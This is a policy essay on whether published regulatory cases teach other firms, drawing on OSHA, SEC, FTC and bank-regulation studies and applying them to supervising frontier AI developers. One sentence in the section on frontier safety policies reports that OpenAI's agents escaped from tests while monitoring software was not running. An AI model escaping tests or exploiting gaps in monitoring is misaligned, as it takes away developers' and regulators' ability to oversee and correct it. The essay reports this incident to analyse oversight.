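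These press releases also contained fairly little practical guidance. A 2009 release about a poultry plant in Georgia criticised missing guardrails and the use of flexible cords instead of fixed wiring. OSHA already had detailed rules on both, so a manager who read the story mostly needed a reason to obey them. A frontier developer reading about another company's failed safeguards may be willing to act but have no detailed rules to follow.

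Pressure from workers might carry over better from factories to AI companies. AI engineers are scarce and can leave for a competitor, so an employer has reason to care what they think of a damning report. But they may press less hard for safety than factory workers who could be injured themselves, because an unsafe AI model mostly endangers outsiders.

### Letters that show what the regulator wanted changed

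The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes correspondence that is closer to the Snap decision. Its staff review companies' filings and write to a company when they find something deficient or unclear. The company replies, sometimes several times, until the staff say they have no further comments. Since 2005 the SEC has published these exchanges after they end, so other companies can see the original disclosure, the objection and the answer that settled it.

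Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, studied the section of companies' filings that describes the risks they face. They looked only at companies that had received no comment letter themselves. Some of these had an industry leader, a close rival or many peers whose risk section had drawn SEC comments, and the rest were the comparison group.

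Companies in the first group changed the wording of their own risk sections more in the following year. After a letter to the industry leader, they also disclosed more company-specific information, which the researchers measured by removing language common to the industry or the market. Companies that became more specific were then less likely to receive SEC comments on their new filings.

This is better evidence of learning than the OSHA study provides. Comment letters are routine for public companies, so shame probably explains little of the response. A company that only wanted to appear responsive could have added general warnings, but these companies worked out from another company's letter what sort of text would satisfy the staff, and apparently got it right.

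But the SEC does not choose at random which companies to write to. If a new kind of cyberattack alarmed a whole industry, staff might write to the leader in the same year that its competitors would have rewritten their risk sections anyway. Brown and colleagues also measured wording, and a company can describe a risk more precisely without reducing it. Rewriting a few paragraphs takes far less work than rebuilding a safety test.

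Bills, Cating and colleagues (2024), in *The spillover effect of SEC comment letters through audit firms*, studied goodwill write-downs, a response that companies have more reason to avoid. When one company buys another for more than its identifiable assets are worth, it records the difference as an asset called goodwill. If the purchase turns out badly, the buyer should write the goodwill down, which managers dislike because it can hurt the share price and their own reputations. The study covered companies whose goodwill was at risk but that had received no SEC comment about it. These companies were more likely to take a write-down if their audit firm had other clients that had received SEC comments about goodwill.

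Those other clients' letters were not yet public, but the auditors had seen them while helping to draft the replies, and appear to have passed the SEC's views on to the rest of their clients. The effect was largest among companies in the same industry that used the same local audit office, where the same individuals often work on several audits. The researchers controlled for letters that were already public, though companies do not end up with the same auditor at random either.

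So firms can learn from a case before it is published if they share a well-informed adviser. This makes it harder to show that publication caused a change. AI developers might also learn from each other's cases this way, through outside testers and the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028. Financial auditors have unusual leverage, however, because a company needs their approval. Bills and colleagues note that Brown's team found no sign of auditors spreading changes to risk sections, which auditors do not audit. An AI tester might have just as little influence if a company is free to ignore its report.

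### Publication changes the regulator as well

Both kinds of study treat the regulator's behaviour as fixed, but officials may decide differently when they know outsiders will read their decisions. In 1989, after a wave of savings-and-loan failures, the US Congress required bank regulators to publish their enforcement orders, most of which they had kept private. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) compares orders from before and after the change.

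Once regulators had to publish their orders, they issued more of them, intervened sooner, and relied more on signals that the public could observe. The orders also became longer and more complex, with more boilerplate. Regulators intervened sooner and more often in counties where more people read newspapers, which is some evidence that public attention itself made a difference.

The comparison is mainly between two periods, and a lot else was happening to American banks around 1989. Regulators had just been through a crisis and might have become stricter even without a duty to publish. The newspaper result makes that explanation less convincing, because the effect of a general crackdown should not depend on local readership. But counties with many newspaper readers may also differ in other ways, so the result does not rule that explanation out.

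Kleymenova and Tomy's findings make any spillover from published orders harder to interpret. If other banks behaved better after 1989, they might have been learning from the orders, or simply reacting to a regulator that had begun to act faster and more often. The increase in boilerplate hinders learning in particular, because an order full of standard phrases can still frighten a competitor but gives it less to copy.

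A regulator of frontier AI could drift the same way. The public cannot see most of what matters inside a developer, including tests of unreleased models and the company's internal use of its systems. An official who expects outside scrutiny may find it easier to justify acting on a chatbot's embarrassing public answers than on a worrying pattern in confidential test records. The quality of the published reasons would also need to be checked, since officials and their lawyers may settle on wording that is safe to repeat.

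### Reading settlements like court decisions

In American privacy law, firms have long treated individual cases as general guidance. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a statute that forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and has used that phrase against companies that break their privacy promises or protect customers' data badly. Nearly all of these cases end in consent orders, so courts have seldom ruled on what the phrase requires.

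In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that the FTC's privacy settlements came to work much like court decisions. When the FTC settles, it publishes a complaint setting out what it thinks the company did wrong, along with the order the company has accepted. Privacy lawyers compare each new complaint with earlier ones and advise their clients accordingly. The FTC tries to stay consistent with its previous cases, which gives lawyers a reason to keep reading them.

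Published cases influence other firms largely through repetition. In 2003 the FTC settled with the clothing company Guess over a website that was vulnerable to a well-known attack and exposed customers' credit card numbers. The next year it brought much the same complaint against the pet supplies retailer Petco. After that, a lawyer for a third retailer could say fairly confidently that the FTC expected websites to withstand that attack. Solove and Hartzog believe that repeated cases like these made vague standards so specific that they began to resemble rules.

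The main objection is that no court has tested these settlements. A settlement shows what one company was willing to accept, which can differ a good deal from what the law requires. Suppose, with invented figures, that a disputed security measure would cost a company $2 million and a court battle would cost $5 million. The company should settle even if it is 90% sure of winning, because fighting has an expected cost of $5.2 million. Competitors who read the resulting order may then conclude that the law requires the measure. A settlement can also understate what the law requires, because an agency short of lawyers may accept less than a court would have given it.

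Gus Hurwitz, another law professor, develops this criticism in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (2016). Common-law courts hear both sides and have to explain why one loses. An FTC complaint gives only the agency's side, and the company that settles has little reason to spend money correcting it for the benefit of others.

The FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, shows how the problem arises with AI. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and had kept photos after people deactivated their accounts. The company agreed to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Other developers could learn that the FTC was willing to demand the deletion of a model, but not whether a judge would have ordered it. Everalbum had already closed the app, so it may have had less to lose than a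 company whose main product depended on such a model.

Solove and Hartzog are right that a settlement can still be useful to a cautious company. Most firms would rather avoid an investigation than win one, so the agency's view matters more to them than a court's. Whether settlements give companies fair notice of what the law requires is a separate question. A lawyer who advises a client to follow the latest settlement is partly passing on know-how and partly warning about the regulator, and the two are hard to tell apart.

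The evidence that companies changed their practice is also weaker than in the studies of OSHA and the SEC. It consists mainly of how lawyers talk and write, and of interviews such as those Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan published in 2011. The chief privacy officers they interviewed described the FTC as an important influence on their work. But these officers were recognised leaders in the field, and the interviews included no comparison group of companies that had not followed the cases.

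### Twelve companies with similar safety policies

Frontier developers have converged on some common language, largely without published regulatory cases. In 2023, METR proposed that developers write down which dangerous abilities they would test for and what they would do if a model had them. The first company adopted such a policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 had done so. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares these policies.

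| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Measures to prevent misuse of a deployed model | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
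| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The policies in the table contain 89 of a possible 108 elements, or 82%. All nine elements appear in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, while Cohere's policy contains four. The three elements found in every policy are also among the easiest to promise. Fewer companies committed to halting development or to testing that could reveal unwelcome abilities.

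Companies adopted these policies quickly compared with most regulation, which shows that they can learn a format from one another without waiting for a regulator to decide a case. Governments also contributed. They obtained the promises in Seoul, and by the end of 2025 both the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 called for thresholds of this kind. Because SB 53 now requires large developers to have such policies, later similarities will be weaker evidence of voluntary learning.

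Firms can also make different commitments under similar headings. In the versions that METR compared, Anthropic and OpenAI both set a threshold for models that could help people with modest training produce biological weapons. Anthropic's refers to significant help to "create/obtain and deploy" such weapons. OpenAI's refers to help in creating a known threat, measured against the tools available in 2021. On a literal reading, a model that helped a novice make a weapon but not deploy it could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical test scores, while Microsoft described its thresholds in words because it wanted flexibility.

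Shared wording is therefore weak evidence of shared practice. METR compared the text of the policies. Checking whether companies follow them would require other evidence, such as dated test records and minutes of launch decisions. OpenAI's policy contained all nine elements in December 2025. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from tests on which the company's monitoring software was not running. This did not necessarily breach the policy, but a reader could not have predicted it from the policy's text.

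A published case would fill part of this gap. A new developer can learn from the policies which subjects to cover. A decision about one company's tests could show what happened when someone applied a threshold to an actual model, what the staff disputed and whether the regulator found the result good enough. The policies would also make such a decision easier to use, because a company could look up the matching passage in its own policy.

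### Looking for the same effect in AI

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to measure whether a regulatory case about one AI company changed what other companies did. The British hub's claims of wider reach and the law firms' notes on the Snap decision suggest only that people read these cases.

The SEC's comment letters would be the easiest place to begin. Mogilevich, Ho and colleagues, in *SEC Comment Letter Trend*, counted at least 92 comments about companies' statements on AI in a sample issued since 2021. A researcher could use the method of Brown and colleagues to see whether competitors that received no letter became more specific about their own use of AI. The effect of a letter would be hard to isolate, because so many companies have been rewriting their statements on AI over this period. The study would also measure disclosure to investors, which is only loosely related to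 safety.

A regulator that oversees many firms could test the effect of a published case with an experiment. The FCA, for example, could publish a case for everyone but also send it, with a short explanation, to 100 firms chosen at random from 200 similar ones. Six months later it would check all 200 for the fault described. If 40 of the firms that were sent the case had fixed the fault, compared with 20 of the others, chance would be an unlikely explanation. To test whether firms were learning from the reasoning or reacting to fear of enforcement, the FCA could send some firms the full reasoning and others only a notice that it had acted against a company over that kind of fault. If both groups improved equally, the reasoning would have added little.

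No such experiment is possible with four frontier developers. If a regulator published a decision about one of them and the other three changed their practice within a year, they might all have been responding to the same news reports, or to a new model that made the danger obvious. Researchers would have to trace the change inside each company by asking when someone first proposed it, what the proposal cited and whether the engineers already knew about the problem.

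Unusual details could help trace whether one firm copied another. For example, OpenAI gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a severe alert before they pause a test. If two competitors adopted a 30-minute limit soon after OpenAI described its own, they very probably copied it, since teams working independently could as easily have chosen 20 minutes or an hour. But they could have copied the limit without understanding the reasons for it, and their night shift might not actually stop a test. An official with access to the alert logs could check whether staff stop tests when the limit passes.

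## Legitimacy: when non-binding guidance binds in practice

Nobody has much reason to object if a firm copies a published case because it finds the reasoning useful. But when a firm copies it because ignoring a regulator's advice is too risky, the regulator has in effect made a general rule without the public notice and comment that American law usually requires. Critics have accused agencies of this for decades. *How agencies make law without making law*, from the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian legal group, urges Congress to overturn guidance documents that work like rules, using a statute that would also stop a later administration from issuing anything substantially similar.

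Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) examines how far the accusation is true. Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, most of them for 60 to 90 minutes. About a quarter were career officials, 48% worked in industry, and 19% worked for unions and other non-governmental organisations. Of the 100 interviewees outside the agencies, 58 were former officials. He started with contacts at the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, and asked each interviewee to suggest others with experience of guidance.

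Parrillo concluded that firms often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance, and that officials are sometimes inflexible about it. But he also found firms that felt little pressure and officials who were open to other approaches. He disagrees with an influential 1992 article by Robert Anthony, who thought agencies often coerced firms on purpose. Parrillo traces the pressure mostly to the statutes Congress wrote, and the inflexibility to demands for consistency and a shortage of staff time.

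His method is good for discovering how the pressure works, but it can't establish how common that pressure is. He found his interviewees through personal recommendations, and nearly half were experts on two agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He also didn't study any AI regulator.

### Why firms follow advice they may ignore

Parrillo finds that firms have the strongest incentives to follow guidance when they need the agency's approval. A drug company that disagrees with the FDA's advice on trial design may be legally free to run the trial its own way, but a few months' delay in approval could cost far more than following the advice. A firm that deals with the same officials year after year, as a bank does, has a different reason to comply, since winning a small argument may not be worth damaging the relationship.

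Some of the pressure to follow published guidance comes from inside the firm. Compliance staff tend to favour following it, partly because an employee who recommended ignoring it would have to justify that recommendation if anything went wrong.

Even a firm with no continuing relationship with the agency must consider the risk of a single enforcement case. Parrillo divides that risk into the chance of detection (d), the cost of the proceeding whatever its outcome (c), the chance that the agency establishes a violation (v) and the penalty (s). The expected cost of ignoring the guidance is then d × (c + v × s). Suppose, with invented figures, that d is 10%, c is $20 million in legal fees and delay, v is 50% and s is $10 million. Ignoring the guidance would cost $2.5 million on average, and still $2 million if the firm were certain to win. A firm that could comply for $1.5 million would therefore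 expect to save money by complying, even if it knew that the guidance misread the law.

The incentives to follow guidance are weak in some areas, and Parrillo includes the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) consumer protection work among them. Solove and Hartzog, by contrast, describe privacy lawyers studying every FTC settlement. These accounts can both be right, because a large technology company with a privacy department may follow each new case closely while thousands of ordinary businesses reasonably expect never to hear from the FTC.

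### How much pressure a frontier developer feels

The same incentives apply unevenly to frontier developers, and would become much stronger under the kind of supervision that Wills proposes.

| Reason to follow guidance | Frontier developers in the US today | Under Wills's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Need for approval | Weak, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois do not make a release depend on official permission | Strong, because supervisors could delay a launch |
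| Continuing relationship | Moderate, through regular reports to a small number of officials | Strong, because officials would have standing access |
| Cautious staff | Present, but with uncertain influence | Probably stronger, since staff could raise concerns with supervisors |
| Fear of an enforcement case | Growing, though outsiders can see little of what happens inside a company | Strong, because supervisors would detect more |

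Many people at frontier developers worry about safety, and guidance could give them something to cite in an internal argument. But their concerns do not always reach whoever makes the decision, as with the warning signs that OpenAI missed in May 2026.

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack has made enforcement less hypothetical. A competitor would probably take official advice on running hacking tests seriously, whatever its legal force. Still, a developer that disagreed with the advice could launch its model anyway. If a supervisor could delay the launch, its advice would work much like a licence condition.

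If a regulator had standing access and power over launches, other developers would be far more likely to follow its published case guidance, but that guidance would also be harder to defend as mere advice.

### People who had no part in the case

A regulator examining one firm hears mainly from that firm. Nina Mendelson, a law professor, argued in a 2007 article that this is a particular problem for the people regulation is supposed to protect. Companies often hear about guidance through their contacts at the agency, and can contest it if the agency tries to enforce it. A patient or a parent usually can do neither. If the guidance is too lenient, firms will follow it, so no enforcement case will arise in which anyone can object.

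In the ICO's case against Snap, the regulator and the company settled between them what an adequate assessment of the risks to teenagers looked like. Parents benefited from being able to read the reasons afterwards, but by then Snap had an approved assessment and other developers had a model to copy. In the hypothetical decision about OpenAI's hacking tests, Hugging Face would be an obvious organisation to consult, as would smaller developers, which might later have to explain why they had not adopted the same monitoring.

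A legally required comment period would not by itself give ordinary people much influence. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found in a 2006 study of lower-profile federal rules that businesses submitted most of the comments, and that agencies tended to change the rules in businesses' favour. Mendelson suggested letting anyone petition an agency to change its guidance and requiring the agency to answer. This would take fewer resources than full rulemaking and would help people who learn about a case only after a regulator publishes it.

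### Standards that firms discover too late

The company in the first case may have the strongest complaint, because it had no earlier case to read. In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times and stole payment card details for more than 619,000 customers. The FTC sued, arguing that such poor security was an "unfair" practice. Wyndham replied that the FTC had never told businesses what security the law required.

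The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that defence in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). Because the judges were interpreting the statute without deferring to the FTC, Wyndham needed only fair notice that a court might read the statute to cover its conduct, not certainty about the FTC's interpretation. The judges thought that an FTC guide for businesses and the complaints in earlier settled cases had given some additional warning, and that a company hacked for the second time had less excuse for being surprised.

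When the FTC settles a case, it publishes a complaint and a consent order. The court thought the consent orders were of little use to Wyndham, because they admitted no liability and mostly set out future duties. It found the complaints more useful because they described what each company had done wrong. A regulator that wants to give fair notice should therefore take more care over its account of the facts and reasons than over the terms of the settlement.

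In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a small medical laboratory, to set up a "reasonable" security programme. The FTC had issued the order because an employee installed file-sharing software that exposed a file on about 9,300 patients. The court held that the order did not identify anything specific that LabMD had to do or stop doing, so a judge could not fairly punish the company for breaking it. The court did not decide whether LabMD had received fair notice of the standard before the breach. Afterwards, the FTC began to write more specific requirements into its data security orders and, as a side effect, other firms could learn more from them.

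An AI regulator could reduce the unfairness by announcing a new standard in one case and penalising only later violations. The ICO did something close to this with Snap, since its criticisms of the first four assessments led to no order or fine. This approach would be too generous to a company that had ignored an obvious danger, but it suits cases where competent developers could honestly have disagreed about what testing was adequate. Even then, developers cannot fully rely on a published case, because the agency may change its mind, as the FTC did when it set aside its order against the AI writing service Rytr.

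### Guidance that never reaches a court

American courts generally review an agency's action only once it is final and has legal consequences. A firm that follows non-binding advice has no order to appeal, and a firm that ignores it may have to wait for an enforcement case that never comes. Few firms will provoke such a case just to find out whether the advice is lawful.

When someone manages to challenge a guidance document, judges focus on its wording, such as whether the agency wrote "shall" or "may", so agencies have learned to avoid mandatory language. Parrillo found only one appeals court decision that clearly relied only on officials' rigid use of a document. A lawyer can therefore protect a document from review by removing every "shall", without changing how anyone uses it.

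Published cases may be even harder to challenge. The firm involved has often agreed to the result, and its rivals were not parties to the case. A start-up that thinks a sandbox report sets too strict a standard has no obvious way to challenge it in court.

European courts have been somewhat more willing to review non-binding documents. In 2016, the European Banking Authority issued guidelines on how banks should design and oversee products for ordinary customers. France's banking supervisor, the ACPR, announced in 2017 that it would apply them. The French banking federation, the FBF, challenged that announcement before France's highest administrative court, which referred the matter to the EU's Court of Justice.

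In *FBF v. ACPR* (2021), the Court of Justice held that the European Banking Authority's guidelines were not binding, so nobody could bring a direct action to annul them. But it also held that a national court could ask it whether they were valid, and it found that the Authority had not exceeded its powers. The banks had good reason to want a ruling, because national supervisors had to make every effort to comply with the guidelines and explain any refusal.

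This route is slow and not always available. The ruling came almost four years after the French supervisor's announcement, and it depended on a national court that was willing to hear the challenge. An AI developer might be able to challenge European guidelines in the same way if a national authority had adopted them. For general-purpose models, though, the European Commission is the supervisor, so there may be no national decision to contest. A frontier developer might have to wait until the Commission issued a binding decision against it before it could bring a challenge.

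### Comment periods and real exceptions

The main defence of guidance is that officials would have to exercise their discretion with or without it. An agency barred from publishing its views until it completes a rulemaking will often apply them unannounced. Estimates that Parrillo cites put the volume of guidance at 20, 40 or 200 times that of regulations, so agencies could not turn all of it into rules. Withholding guidance would not help Mendelson's patients and parents either, because they cannot object to a standard they have never seen.

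This is a good argument against banning guidance, but it does not excuse an agency from inviting comments or considering alternatives. In 2017, ACUS adopted best practices on both, based on Parrillo's study. It recommends that agencies say clearly that a policy statement does not bind the public, and that they give people a fair opportunity to argue for a different lawful approach. It also asks agencies to consider public participation when they prepare a statement, weighing the likely benefit against the time and staff required.

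Regulators can take public comments even on a single case. The FTC normally takes comments on a proposed consent order for 30 days before making it final, though it seldom changes the order much as a result. After deciding a case, an AI regulator could leave the result alone and invite comments only on whether its reasoning should apply to other developers. The company would get a prompt answer, and competitors and the public could object before officials began treating that answer as a norm.

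Exceptions are hard for agencies to grant. If officials let one firm depart from the guidance, its rivals may suspect favouritism and others may demand the same treatment. Parrillo recommends "principled flexibility", in which an agency explains each departure and allows it for anyone in similar circumstances. But somebody has to evaluate the request, obtain approval from senior officials, and record the decision where others can find it. He treats this work as a major reason why agencies stay rigid.

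Frontier AI is one of the few fields where a regulator could probably consider each request for an exception individually. If four developers each asked for three exceptions a year, officials would have 12 decisions to write. The FCA could not give the same individual attention to all the financial firms it supervises. Each explained exception would also become a new published case, showing developers where the earlier case stopped applying.

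Developers would still have to be willing to ask. Parrillo found that firms may fear that a challenge will damage their relationship with officials, and that senior officials have institutional reasons to support their subordinates. ACUS suggests that agencies consider giving these requests to a part of the agency likely to be open to them. An agency that has a small specialist staff and deals with only a few companies may have trouble finding anyone on staff who has not already taken a side.

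### The dispute over making policy through adjudication

Under *Chenery*, American agencies can make policy through contested orders, which raise the same concerns more sharply because they are binding. Critics object that the agency applies new policy to past conduct, and that the same agency often investigates, prosecutes and judges. Defenders reply that the agency must deal with real facts, explain itself and answer to a reviewing court, none of which is guaranteed when an official gives private advice.

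The Ninth Circuit sided with the critics in *Ford Motor Co. v. FTC* (1981). The FTC had ordered an Oregon car dealer to change how it calculated what it owed customers after reselling their repossessed cars. The court thought the FTC was really trying to create a nationwide rule for dealers, and held that it should have used rulemaking. Other courts have mostly declined to follow this decision. Taken literally, it would make case-by-case norm-building unlawful once rulings began to shape the conduct of companies outside the case.

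Recent rulings have left *Chenery* in place but changed what an agency gains from deciding a case itself. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the 40-year-old practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, so judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. This changes little for guidance, because informal documents had rarely received such deference since 2001. Judges may still be persuaded by an agency's interpretation if it is thorough, consistent and well reasoned, which gives regulators another reason to publish their full reasoning and not only their conclusions.

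The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud in its own tribunal. The defendant had a right to a jury because the claim closely resembled ordinary fraud.

The Fifth Circuit extended that reasoning to the FTC in March 2026. Intuit had advertised a "free" version of TurboTax that was free only for people with simple tax returns, which most Americans do not have. The FTC asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction, but the judge refused. It then brought the case before its own administrative judge, won, and ordered Intuit not to advertise any product as free for 20 years unless it met detailed conditions.

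In *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, the court threw out the FTC's order (Jones, 2026). Judge Edith Jones reasoned that the Constitution gives judicial power to the courts, and that Congress cannot transfer it to an agency when a claim is of a kind that courts have traditionally heard. Deceptive advertising claims, like the old actions for fraud and deceit, center on a material false statement. The FTC pointed out that, unlike a plaintiff alleging fraud, it does not have to prove intent or harm. Jones replied that the Supreme Court had found similar differences in *Jarkesy* and had not thought they mattered.

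The court limited its ruling to deceptive advertising and did not decide whether the FTC may still judge other unfair practices or unfair methods of competition. It sent the case back to the agency instead of dismissing it. Judge James Ho joined the decision but wrote separately to attack the idea of an agency that combines legislative, executive and judicial powers. In June the Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling. It called the decision narrow and noted that the FTC remained free to bring such claims in federal court.

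Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the ruling as a fundamental disruption of the FTC's methods in that circuit. The circuit covers only Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business or where it used the disputed practice. Intuit, which is based in California, chose the Fifth Circuit. A chatbot company that advertises nationally could do the same, so the ruling may influence the FTC's decisions well beyond those three states.

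In the same month as the Justice Department's letter, the Supreme Court showed that this argument has limits. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered four mobile phone carriers to pay almost $200 million in total for mishandling customers' location data. In *FCC v. AT&T*, the Court upheld the procedure by eight votes to one, because a carrier that refuses to pay owes nothing until the government wins a jury trial. The carriers had objected that no company wants to defy its main regulator, but the Court did not think this made the orders binding.

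That is very close to the dispute about guidance. The Court considers whether an order has legal effect, whereas Parrillo's interviewees described what a company will actually do. The ruling also reversed a Fifth Circuit decision that Jones had cited in *Intuit*. It probably does not help the FTC much, though, because an FTC order becomes binding if the company does not appeal in time, and the FCC's orders did not.

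Advisory documents such as exit reports should be safe from these challenges because they impose nothing. Consent orders are probably safe too, since Jones distinguished several precedents on the ground that the parties had agreed to the agency's role. The main effect is on contested deception claims, which matter a good deal for AI. Sayyed (2026), in a comment to the FTC, cites the agency's actions against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado, all over misleading claims about how well an AI product worked.

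If a company refuses to settle such a case, a judge may now have to write the decision. That answers the criticism that no court ever tests the FTC's views. But litigation is slow and expensive, so the FTC might bring fewer cases or settle more of them on weak terms, leaving other firms with less guidance.

### A proposed policy on AI accuracy

A current example of guidance with a comment period is the FTC's proposed policy statement on AI companies that distort their systems' outputs. The FTC (2026) published it on 1 July 2026 and accepted comments until the end of the month. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, the proposal says a company may be deceiving users if it deliberately steers a system towards undisclosed ideological or other aims that conflict with what users reasonably expect. Mistakes caused by technical limitations generally do not count as deception, and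 a sufficiently prominent disclosure may protect the company.

Agencies do not normally have to invite comments on a policy statement, but TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, had asked the FTC to do so in March, citing earlier federal rules on good guidance practice. *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, a note by the law firm BCLP, called the comment period a "curious step". The draft had no legal force and the FTC could still have abandoned it, but the note advised clients to review their AI tools and disclosures carefully, and Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) gave companies a similar checklist.

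The Federal Register entry for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) recorded 40 comments by 26 July, five days before the deadline. Some of the later comments came from groups representing the kind of people Mendelson had in mind. The National Consumer Law Center, on behalf of low-income clients, objected in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC wrongly treats attempts to remove discrimination from an AI system as making it less accurate. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), with eight other organisations, asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) made the same request, as did the digital rights group EFF (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*).

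Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) argue in *Comments of TechFreedom* that the policy would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They say the FTC cannot enforce a company's promise of objectivity without judging for itself what is objective. They note that in 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he saw no way to do so without evaluating the news itself. They also doubt the FTC could prove that AI companies are doing what it fears.

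Kevin Moriarty, a former adviser at the FTC, reads the proposal more narrowly in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026). He thinks it covers what companies claim about their models but not the models' own statements, so a company could build a chatbot with any politics it liked if it made no contrary claim. His main concern is the claims that the FTC considers implied. The FTC suggests that companies that market AI as a tool for solving problems implicitly promise answers free of ideological bias. Yet the FTC itself refused to treat mere silence as deception in *International Harvester*, a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel, because the concept of deception would then have almost no limits.

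These objections are stronger in some cases than in others. If a company advertised a chatbot as politically neutral but wrote training instructions to make it favour one party, the FTC could compare the advertisement with the instructions without deciding which answers were fair. If the company had made no explicit promise, the danger that Szóka and colleagues describe would be much greater, because officials would have to work out both what users expected and whether the answers fell short.

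The FTC could have used a real case to show what one company promised, what it told its engineers to do and how users reacted. Instead, it speculated in its proposal about what companies might be tempted to do, so commenters had few facts to dispute.

It is also unclear how open the FTC was to persuasion. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered it to explain within 90 days when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful outputs. It missed that deadline by almost four months. According to Moriarty, Colorado had meanwhile replaced the law the order mainly targeted. He also notes that the FTC no longer has commissioners from the opposition party who could criticise its work from inside. As of early December 2026, the FTC had apparently neither adopted nor withdrawn the statement, so nobody can yet say whether the comments made a difference.

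### When one company's practice becomes everyone's norm

A regulator that learns from one developer also risks adopting that developer's views. Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. With published cases, it could also come to serve one company at the expense of others, even if nobody offers a bribe or a job. The richest developer can send more engineers to meetings and propose a more polished solution. If officials accept and publish it, that company's practice becomes the standard by which they judge its rivals.

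The norm may then be too expensive for other developers. If officials approve a monitoring system that needs 30 engineers at $500,000 each, it costs $15 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer earning $15 billion, and 25% for one earning $60 million. If a cheaper system would have protected the public just as well, the published case has mainly protected the larger company from competition.

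The norm may equally be too weak. A leading developer has an incentive to offer what it already does and describe anything more as impractical, and officials with no comparable company to examine may believe it. A regulator that built its norm from the common elements of the safety policies METR compared could likewise leave out the more uncomfortable commitments, such as running tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities.

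AI companies' support for regulation is difficult to interpret. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that were asking for more safety rules while also seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to AI development. The companies might want to slow a dangerous race, hinder competitors, or both.

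A norm can suit a large company without being the result of capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in their 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Published reasons can supply part of that evidence. Outsiders could check whether the accepted solution was the company's own proposal, which alternatives officials considered, and why they rejected the cheaper or stricter ones. Outsiders still could not see what the company said informally, or which option it persuaded officials never to examine.

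Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more active safeguard in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A public interest group would get the same information as the regulator, a seat at the negotiations and the power to take enforcement action if the regulator fails to. For frontier AI, the group would need people with security clearance and enough technical knowledge to question an engineer's claims, and developers might be trying to hire the same people. Full access could also make companies less candid. A regulator could start by showing such a group a draft of its reasons, with dangerous details removed, and by asking a smaller developer whether it could achieve the same protection another way.

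## Consistency between officials, agencies and administrations

A developer that follows a published case risks having its own system examined by someone who reasons differently from the official who decided that case. The examiner might be a stricter colleague of that official, an agency in another country, or a commissioner appointed by a new president. Publishing cases helps outsiders notice such disagreements but doesn't resolve them.

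### Two examiners for one bank

State-chartered banks in the United States provide an unusually clean test of consistency between agencies. Under the Riegle Act of 1994, many of them alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed cycle of 12 or 18 months. Both examiners apply the same rules and use the same rating scale. Banks can't time their examinations to get the more lenient examiner in a bad year, so any steady gap between state and federal ratings should come from the examiners.

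Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. The gap between federal and state ratings was widest for the quality of a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios under federal examiners. Some of these changes began before the federal examiner arrived. If banks were preparing for a stricter examination, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

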